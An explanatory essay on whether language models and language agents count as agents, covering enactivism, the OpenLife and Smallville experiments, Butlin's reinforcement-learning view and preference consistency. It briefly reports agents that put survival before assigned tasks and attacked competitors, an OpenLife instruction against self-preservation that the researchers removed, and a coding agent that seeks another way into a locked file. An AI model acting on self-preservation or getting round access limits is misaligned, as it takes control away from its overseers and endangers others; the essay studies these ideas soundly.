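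Chen and Chen ran the main experiments on two separate groups of 200 trained agents. They compared each agent with a version that ignored the style of the request and the identity of the partner. In the first group, when the full agents answered, they gave the right kind of answer 69% of the time, compared with 48% for the other versions. Across the two groups, the full agents survived 1.4 to 1.6 encounters longer (5% to 6%). Learning about individuals helped more when a partner went against the usual pattern, adding 3.1 to 3.4 encounters.

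The agent's health had a smaller effect on what it did. Lowering its health from enough for about 50 more encounters to enough for about one shifted only about 5% of the probability between actions.

### What happens when damage doesn't last

The next experiment continued each agent's life in three ways. In one version, damage accumulated until the agent died. In another, the agent took damage each turn, but the software restored its health before the next turn. In the third, the agent took no damage and earned points for winning protection.

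In all three versions, the right kind of answer raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points over the wrong kind. When the software restored the agent's health after each turn, the right answer added about 0.30 encounters to the agent's expected life immediately afterwards, but this difference fell to 0.0000 by the start of the next turn. Over 40 turns, paying attention to style and partner added 1.0 to 1.3 turns of life in the version where damage lasted, and none in the other two.

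Chen and Chen conclude that precariousness makes a separate contribution, because it lets what the agent says affect its future. That is correct, but the result of 0.0000 was inevitable. If the software restores the agent to the same health after every turn, its last answer can't affect its health at the start of the next one. The experiment confirms that the simulation works as intended, but it couldn't have produced evidence against the theory.

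A more informative result is that the agents still used language effectively when the software restored their health, so that damage didn't last. Their scores for choosing the right kind of answer were still 0.20 to 0.22. They had already learned the pattern in lives where damage lasted, so this doesn't directly show that they could have learned it with nothing at stake. But the learning rule used only the partners' responses, not the agent's health, so there is little reason to think they couldn't have. Birhane and McGann are therefore right that skilful use of words is poor evidence of having something to lose. The result also suggests that a system can acquire at least some linguistic skills without having anything to lose.

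### Does simulated mortality count?

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) helps to distinguish temporary failure from mortality. When a program learning a video game loses a life, the game usually restarts, and the loss is just one more event to learn from. A mortal agent can enter a state from which it can't continue and no outside reset brings it back. Chen and Chen's agent is mortal in this sense when its damage lasts.

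However, the researchers could save a copy of each agent and continue its life in several ways, which nobody can do with a bacterium. This doesn't settle whether the agents are mortal, since people are mortal even though a paramedic can sometimes revive someone whose heart has stopped. Christov-Moore and colleagues say what matters is whether the agent itself can do anything to recover.

A better objection is that the simulated agent can lose health and still read requests just as well, with the program that selects its actions intact. They treat embodiment as a matter of degree, depending on how far the environment can change an agent's senses, its way of choosing actions and its means of carrying them out. A starving bacterium loses the machinery it swims with, but when the simulated agent's health falls from 350 to 10, only that number and the calculations that use it change.

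The researchers also set that number and the rule that the agent should try to prolong its life. The agent doesn't produce or repair its body. By the standard of Barandiaran and colleagues, it therefore lacks individuality, and its norm is the kind of externally fixed function they exclude. Chen and Chen acknowledge that a system that produces itself, and whose own organisation generates its norms, would be a stronger and different target.

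None of this shows that a simulation could never be precarious. Barandiaran and colleagues define agency by how processes are organised, not by what they are made of. If a simulation contained processes that really did produce and maintain one another, they would need a reason to exclude it beyond the objection that a simulated bacterium isn't alive, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

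### Why goals might not be enough

A thermostat has a target temperature, but the target belongs to the person who set it. Enactivists require self-production partly to explain how a goal can belong to the system that pursues it. The philosopher Hans Jonas made a similar point about identity. A clock counts as one thing because people treat it as one, so its identity depends on them. If their identity also depended on someone else, the explanation would never end. Some things must therefore have an identity of their own, and Jonas argued that living things do.

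The argument shows that identities cannot all be derived from other identities, but it does not show that an agent's identity must be its own. Borrowed money must originally come from someone who has it, but the last in a chain of borrowers can still spend it. Similarly, a system whose identity and goals came from people might still be able to act on those goals.

Some people also act against their own survival. A hunger striker who refuses food for a political cause is clearly acting, but the action damages the body that, on the simplest version of the theory, it should maintain. Enactivists can reply that people maintain more than their bodies. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that keeps itself going through action, and say that they struggle over their own sentences partly because they see themselves as philosophers. Similarly, the hunger striker may be preserving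 an identity as someone who doesn't give in.

This reply makes the theory more plausible, but it weakens the case for requiring a *living* body. If self-sustaining habits can provide the norms, a machine could qualify by having such habits. A chatbot's manner reinforces itself a little within a conversation, because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. But most of that manner comes from the model's parameters, which stay the same whether or not the chatbot acts in character. A person may lose their French after 30 years without speaking it, but a model would lose nothing in 30 years on an intact disk.

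### Memory, budgets and future machines

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to give language models a continuing life of their own. The researchers ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks without assigning them tasks. Each agent had long-term memory, a schedule that activated it regularly, and files it could rewrite that described who it was and how it should act. Each also had a monthly budget that was reduced by every call to the language model, and the researchers treated running out as death.

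At first, one agent woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it took the name sami and rewrote its self-description to begin with a message to "the next self who wakes up". The agents later gained control over when they woke. When mass posting attracted little response, they posted less and focused on building relationships. The project also reports the first outside income that an agent earned.

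These agents go well beyond Barandiaran and Almendros's partial concession on interactional asymmetry, because they could start activities without a user's prompt and change when they would next run. The case for individuality is weaker. An agent that rewrites the files that will shape its next session helps to make its later self, but the files would last just as well without it. Memory gives an agent a history, but storing that history on a disk makes the agent less precarious. Someone could stop sami for a year and restart it from the same files, whereas a bacterium soon falls apart once its chemistry stops.

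The budget comes closer to providing norms, since an agent that spends badly may really stop running. But the researchers set the rule, and people created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested. Masumori and colleagues don't claim to have created artificial life. The verdict would be harder to defend if an agent had to earn enough to pay for its own computing and nobody would rescue it. Such an agent would still have no metabolism, but *Defining Agency* allows for organisations that sustain themselves without one.

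Masumori and colleagues cite experiments in which models might seem to show the urgency that Birhane and McGann find missing. In an earlier simulation, for example, language-model agents short of resources sometimes put survival before their assigned tasks and attacked competitors. But a model could have learned such behaviour from human writing about staying alive, in which case the behaviour would be purpose-structured. Barandiaran and colleagues consider behaviour alone a weak basis for calling something an agent, and would look at how the system is organised.

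The enactive account therefore counts against current language models without ruling out artificial agents. Birhane and McGann allow that engineers might one day build artificial linguistic agents, but say that fluent text could never show that they had succeeded. Barandiaran and Almendros also leave room for new kinds of digital agency. They suggest that its absence today may be a deliberate safety feature, because a system able to create its own norms could also revolt. OpenLife's underlying software had a default instruction against self-preservation, which the researchers had to remove or reverse to give their agents a chance to act for themselves.

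## The argument that language models can have goals and act on them

Many philosophers think that an agent needs goals and the ability to act on them, but not a living body. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance concerns how well we can predict a system by assuming that it has goals. Functionalism concerns how the system's internal states work together, and a proposal by Patrick Butlin concerns how it learned to behave as it does. Under each account, whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether it is a pre-trained model, a post-trained chatbot or a language agent.

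### Predicting a system from its goals

Taking the intentional stance means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) give Dennett's example of a chess program. It is easier to predict the program's next move by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by working through its code.

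Philosophers disagree about whether a system has beliefs just because the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well. Freire and colleagues treat the stance as a practical tool that implies nothing about what the system is really like. But *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Dennett as saying that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers, Dennett requires that the stance explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

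A pre-trained model does poorly by this standard. It may continue a prompt from a grandmaster's chess game with good moves and one from a beginner's game with blunders. The assumption that it writes plausible continuations predicts both, but the assumption that it wants to win predicts only the good moves. For a chatbot, the assumption that it wants to help predicts a good deal about its replies on almost any subject. The stance is most useful for a language agent. If a coding agent "wants" the tests to pass, we can expect it to read the error message, edit the program and, if a file is locked, look for another way to access it.

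People also take this stance when they shouldn't. Freire and colleagues mention a classic animation in which viewers saw pursuit, fear and escape in the movements of triangles and circles. If a goal only explains a system's behaviour after the fact, that is therefore weak evidence that the system has the goal. It is better evidence if the goal predicts how the system responds to an unexpected obstacle.

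### The party in Smallville

For a functionalist, a desire is a state that does a certain job, such as combining with beliefs to cause actions that would satisfy it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this and related theories to Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Its 25 inhabitants were language agents, each with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. A version of GPT-3.5 made their decisions in a repeating cycle:

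1. Observe: the software writes what is happening around the agent into a memory file, in ordinary sentences.
2. Select: the model scores the memories for importance and picks out those that matter now.
3. Reflect: the model draws general conclusions from them, for example about the agent's relationships, and the software adds these to the file.
4. Plan: the model writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen.

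One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That agent invited the other residents, asked them what activities they would like, and used their suggestions in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take the sentences in an agent's memory to be its beliefs and the statement of its goal to be a desire. Most theories of desire support them:

| Theory | What a desire is | Does the party planner have one? |
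|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism | A tendency to act in ways that would bring something about if one's beliefs were true | Yes |
| Interpretationism | What the best rational interpretation of someone's behaviour says they want | Yes, because the party explains many separate conversations |
| Representationalism | An internal state that has a content and causes behaviour | Yes, in the form of an English sentence |
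| Functionalism based on common sense | Whatever does the job that we ordinarily give to desires | Yes |
| Functionalism based on human psychology | Whatever does the job that scientists find desires doing in people | Perhaps not |
| Theories that require conscious feelings | A tendency that includes feelings such as pleasure | No, or only a borderline case, if the agent isn't conscious |

The sentence about the party is a candidate for a desire only because the whole system uses it to decide what to do. A language agent may therefore have desires that the model inside it lacks, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a model on its own has stable enough desires to be an agent. A chatbot is harder to assess. Post-training may have given it lasting states that work like desires, but researchers would have to find them in the network's activity rather than read them in a file.

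These theories could also imply that fictional characters have desires. A novelist might work out what each character believes and wants, then what each would do next. To exclude such cases, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the characters to a puppet. A puppet may move just like someone with a mind, but the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain it. They suggest that something has no mind if all its behaviour can be explained this way. The party planner passes this test because no one operating it was thinking about its individual invitations.

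However, the model produced those invitations by continuing a description of a townsperson who was planning a party. If the model has thoughts about what the townsperson would do, the townsperson starts to look like a character the model controls. So the more of a mind we attribute to the model, the harder it is to attribute a separate one to the townsperson. The argument works better if the agent is the model together with its files and software, and the townsperson is only a role this larger system plays.

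### Learning from reward

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) looks at how systems come to behave as they do, comparing AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, with DQN, one that learned to play Atari video games. During training, AlexNet receives the right label after each answer, and its answer doesn't affect which photograph comes next. DQN receives only the change in its score, and its moves affect what it sees next. It therefore has to learn to make some moves that are worthwhile only because of what they make possible later.

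DQN does this by estimating Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after action a in situation s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new situation, and γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose a player can take a coin, which scores 1 point and ends the game, or a key, which scores nothing but opens a door worth 10 points. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment covers half the error. The first time the player opens the door, the error is 10, so the value of opening it rises to 5. The next time the player takes the key, the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the value of taking the key rises to 2.25. The coin's value can never exceed 1, so the player now prefers the key, even though taking it scores nothing.

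Butlin counts a system as an agent if it responds selectively to its inputs because of a learning process that takes account of how its outputs affect what happens next. A robot that follows a programmer's route through a maze isn't an agent, because it hasn't learned anything. AlexNet has learned a great deal, but it isn't an agent either, because its learning process didn't take account of the effects of its outputs.

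By this standard, pre-training doesn't produce an agent, because the model's predictions never change the input it gets next. Its outputs do become inputs when people later use it to generate text, but it has never learned to exploit this. Butlin takes the same view of a network trained to copy a successful game player's moves. The two may behave identically, but only the original player learned its moves because of their results.

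This verdict is surprising, since the copy might win just as many games. Butlin replies that whether an output is an action depends on what explains it. But if the copy also adapted as well as the original when someone changed the game, its history would seem a poor reason to deny that it was an agent. If it failed to adapt, we could cite that failure without appealing to its history.

*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides, summarises a later paper in which Butlin says that post-training a chatbot with rewards based on human ratings makes it an agent in a limited way. Each rating applies to a whole reply, so the model can learn to choose early words for what they make possible later. But this training treats each prompt separately. It could teach a model to define a term it will need two sentences later, but not to ask a question now in order to give a better answer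 next time.

According to the slides, Butlin also counts the inhabitants of Smallville as agents, because memory and reflection let them learn which actions serve their goals. His clearest case is Reflexion, a language agent that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results when it tries again. But Butlin thinks that agents don't have to keep learning, and that a system still acts after engineers have fixed its parameters, as long as the right kind of learning explains what it does.

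| Account | Pre-trained model | Post-trained chatbot | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Little use, because its apparent goals change with the text | Useful for predicting replies | Useful for predicting long series of actions |
| Functionalism | Doubtful, because it may lack stable desires | Possible, if training has produced states that work like desires | Yes, on most versions |
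| Butlin | No, or borderline if it can learn from its context | Yes, within a single reply | Yes, if it learns which actions serve its goals |

### What agents can now do

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argued that people should stop treating language agents as if they were normal agents that can keep to coherent goals and adapt to new situations. They thought hallucinations and unpredictability came from the underlying models and that adding external memory would not fix these problems.

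The claim that such agents fail at long tasks is out of date. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as that of the professional who was paid to do it. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

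Work on this scale takes many steps that are useful only for what comes later, which is the kind of evidence Butlin looks for. It also supports the intentional stance, because the goal of a working program in Rust predicts far more of what Claude did than any single instruction would. But a system can pursue a goal for 11 days because someone told it to, so these results don't show that it has lasting preferences of its own.

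### Whether preferences survive rewording

If a model's choice depends on the order of the options, it is hard to say that it has a preference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a test in which 30 models chose between a short-term and a long-term reward. The researchers varied the order of the options, their labels and the situation. Most models gave nearly the same answers whether the labels were "a" and "b" or "x" and "y", although several model families became less consistent over some time spans. Across eight descriptions of the situation, some models' preference for the long term shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others' barely changed.

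Only some of these changes count against a model. A person might reasonably save more when choosing for a household, or when someone has just stressed that thinking ahead is important. But a change of label gives no one a reason to choose differently.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews other studies with differing results. In some, models' answers to questionnaires about politics, morals and personality shifted with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the format of the answers. Other research fitted a single system of values to a model's preferences and found that those values were highly coherent, more so in larger models, and became similar across model families.

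In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) found much less agreement between models. They had nine models generate preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's favourite answers stabilised quickly and changed little when the wording, order or temperature was varied. Favourites differed between models, so the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. This is evidence that such preferences don't come from the prompt alone. They may still not be the model's own, since researchers use answers of this kind to stand in for people in surveys, and a model could give stable answers about what travellers want without wanting those things itself.

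The abstract of a talk, *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, makes the stronger claim that any next-word predictor must have circular preferences. Suppose a model prefers the train to the bus, the bus to the plane and the plane to the train, and will pay £1 for each swap to an option it prefers. After three swaps, it has the ticket it started with and is £3 poorer. That would be a real limit on its rationality, but people sometimes have circular preferences too, and we still think they want things. The argument rules out perfect rationality, a much higher standard than any of the three accounts requires.

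If a model's preferences are steady within one setting but differ between settings, we also need to ask what those preferences belong to. A paper listed on Butlin's PhilPeople profile considers several things that might count as a mind, including one running instance of a model and a character that the model can take on. A preference that disappears in the next conversation might belong to the character but not the model.

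### Whose goals are they?

A sceptic may say that a language agent's goals belong to whoever wrote the prompt. Claude would have moved the code in the opposite direction if the engineer had asked for that.

But people often act on goals that others give them. A builder who puts up a wall for a client is still acting, even though the builder would have put it somewhere else if the client had wanted. The puppet test can be applied in the same way to Claude, which got through an average of about 49,000 lines a day, far more than one engineer could have thought about individually. The engineer's wishes explain why there was a project, but not each step. An agent that has to ask permission for every edit is closer to a puppet, because someone else's decision helps explain each thing it does.

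Not all of a chatbot's tendencies come from its prompt. If you ask for help with a crime and it refuses, your goal can't explain the refusal. The developers' training can, but that doesn't rule out the refusal being the chatbot's own, since upbringing explains many of a person's refusals too.

The sceptic has a better case about desires. The slides describe the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees, although he sees no point in it and doesn't want to hear anything. He pursues a goal, but he doesn't seem to want the radios on in the way people usually want things. Butlin concludes that desire takes more than representing a goal and acting on it. A system must also use the goal in practical reasoning and have acquired its goals through a process that tends to make them fit together. For example, someone who wants both to save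 money and to eat out every night will probably end up wanting one of these less.

Smallville's agents fail the second condition because the researchers wrote the agents' goals and reflection didn't revise them. Some desires may not have to meet this condition, since a sudden craving may fit badly with everything else a person wants. Still, the Radioman example shows that a system could act on a goal without caring about it in any fuller sense. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its aims and limits. The term describes most current language agents well.

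### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not morally responsible for what they produce:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to treat its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
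4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the ability to treat actions as their own.
5. Language models are therefore not morally responsible.

Intentionality here means being about something. Your thought that there is a dog in the yard is about a dog whether or not anyone interprets it, so its intentionality is intrinsic. A thermometer's reading of 22 °C is about the temperature only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If there is no dog, you are mistaken, but a thermometer with the wrong reading is only faulty.

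Keshet's title refers to the random draw that selects each token, which can look like a choice but doesn't commit anyone to anything. Keshet accepts that free will has nothing to do with randomness, so the case for agency, like the case for understanding, depends on how the network arrives at its scores. Some networks, for instance, prepare for a rhyme several words ahead. Keshet replies that even a model that compares several solutions only selects by likelihood, consistency or someone else's scoring rule, and doesn't recognise reasons as reasons.

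That reply leaves out training on checked results, since Keshet says that models learn from existing text and sample only when people use them. A coding model can become more likely to produce a step because it leads to working code, even if few writers would have put that step next. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and argues that systems can reasonably be said to act for reasons if they learn from reward and use a model of their environment to look ahead.

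Keshet also answers functionalists by saying that producing the right outputs for given inputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also require internal states that cause one another in the right ways. Suppose a coding agent records that a missing file is causing an error, looks for the file, finds it and crosses out the explanation. It has corrected itself by checking the world, which makes it more like someone who was wrong about the dog than like a faulty thermometer. Keshet could insist that the record still means nothing *to* the agent, but doesn't specify what evidence would show that a state had meaning for a system, beyond the kinds functionalists already accept.

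### Speech that nothing causes

An older argument concerns freedom in speech. In 1637 Descartes wrote that a machine might produce words when something acted on it, but could never arrange them to suit whatever people said to it. Chomsky drew on this for what he calls the creative aspect of language use. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, explains that it combines three features:

- Speech is free of stimulus control. Someone who sees rain may say "The washing!" or "My father loved this weather", or may say nothing.
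- It is unbounded, since people can express any number of new thoughts.
- It is appropriate, because other people can see how a remark fits the situation even though the situation didn't cause it.

Carchidi argues that a language model can't decide to keep quiet or start a conversation unless someone has programmed it to. When it receives a prompt, it always produces a likely continuation. It can produce endless new strings, but Carchidi doesn't consider this the same as expressing thoughts. Post-training makes its replies suit people's expectations. Carchidi regards this as serving a fixed purpose, whereas people fit what they say to a conversation in an open-ended way.

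Some agents, such as those in OpenLife, now start activities and choose when to be active, although researchers set them up to do so. Carchidi could therefore say that their freedom still comes from instructions. The deeper disagreement is over causes. Carchidi holds that human speech is neither determined nor random, and that science may never be able to explain it. But we say that a model's reply has a cause because engineers can inspect the network and rerun it, and nobody can rerun a person. Human speech may also have causes in the brain that are too complicated to trace.

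Chomsky himself pointed out, in criticising the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, that we can't tell what the stimulus for a remark was until we have heard the remark. Similarly, no one can predict from the prompt "Tell me a story" that a chatbot will write about a lighthouse keeper. Unpredictability from the prompt therefore can't be what separates people from models, though it doesn't show that the chatbot is free.

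Even if Carchidi is right about speech, models could still have goals. Chomsky thinks stimuli control animal communication but not human language, yet a dog that scratches at the door wants to go out. The kind of freedom Carchidi describes may be unique to people, but a system could lack it and still be an agent.

### Acting without being to blame

The same point applies to Keshet's conclusion. Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* defines a morally responsible agent as one that it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish for what it does. A dog that steals a sausage from the table has a goal and acts on it, but it isn't to blame the way a thief is. Keshet's contrasting case is someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure, and that person isn't acting at all. A system could act without being responsible, as the dog does, and language agents could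 be among such systems.

Freire and colleagues also separate moral agency from moral competence, the ability to recognise what matters morally and judge accordingly. A chatbot might give excellent advice about whether to break a promise without itself being answerable for any promise. Keshet suspects that a chatbot would defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, with no way to reconcile the two. Researchers can test how often this happens, as they have with other preferences, but even perfect consistency wouldn't make it fair to punish the chatbot.

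Keshet therefore leaves responsibility with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems. Accepting that a language agent acts doesn't weaken this conclusion. It may strengthen it, because people have to take more care with something that can act on its own, such as a dog, than with a tool such as a hammer.
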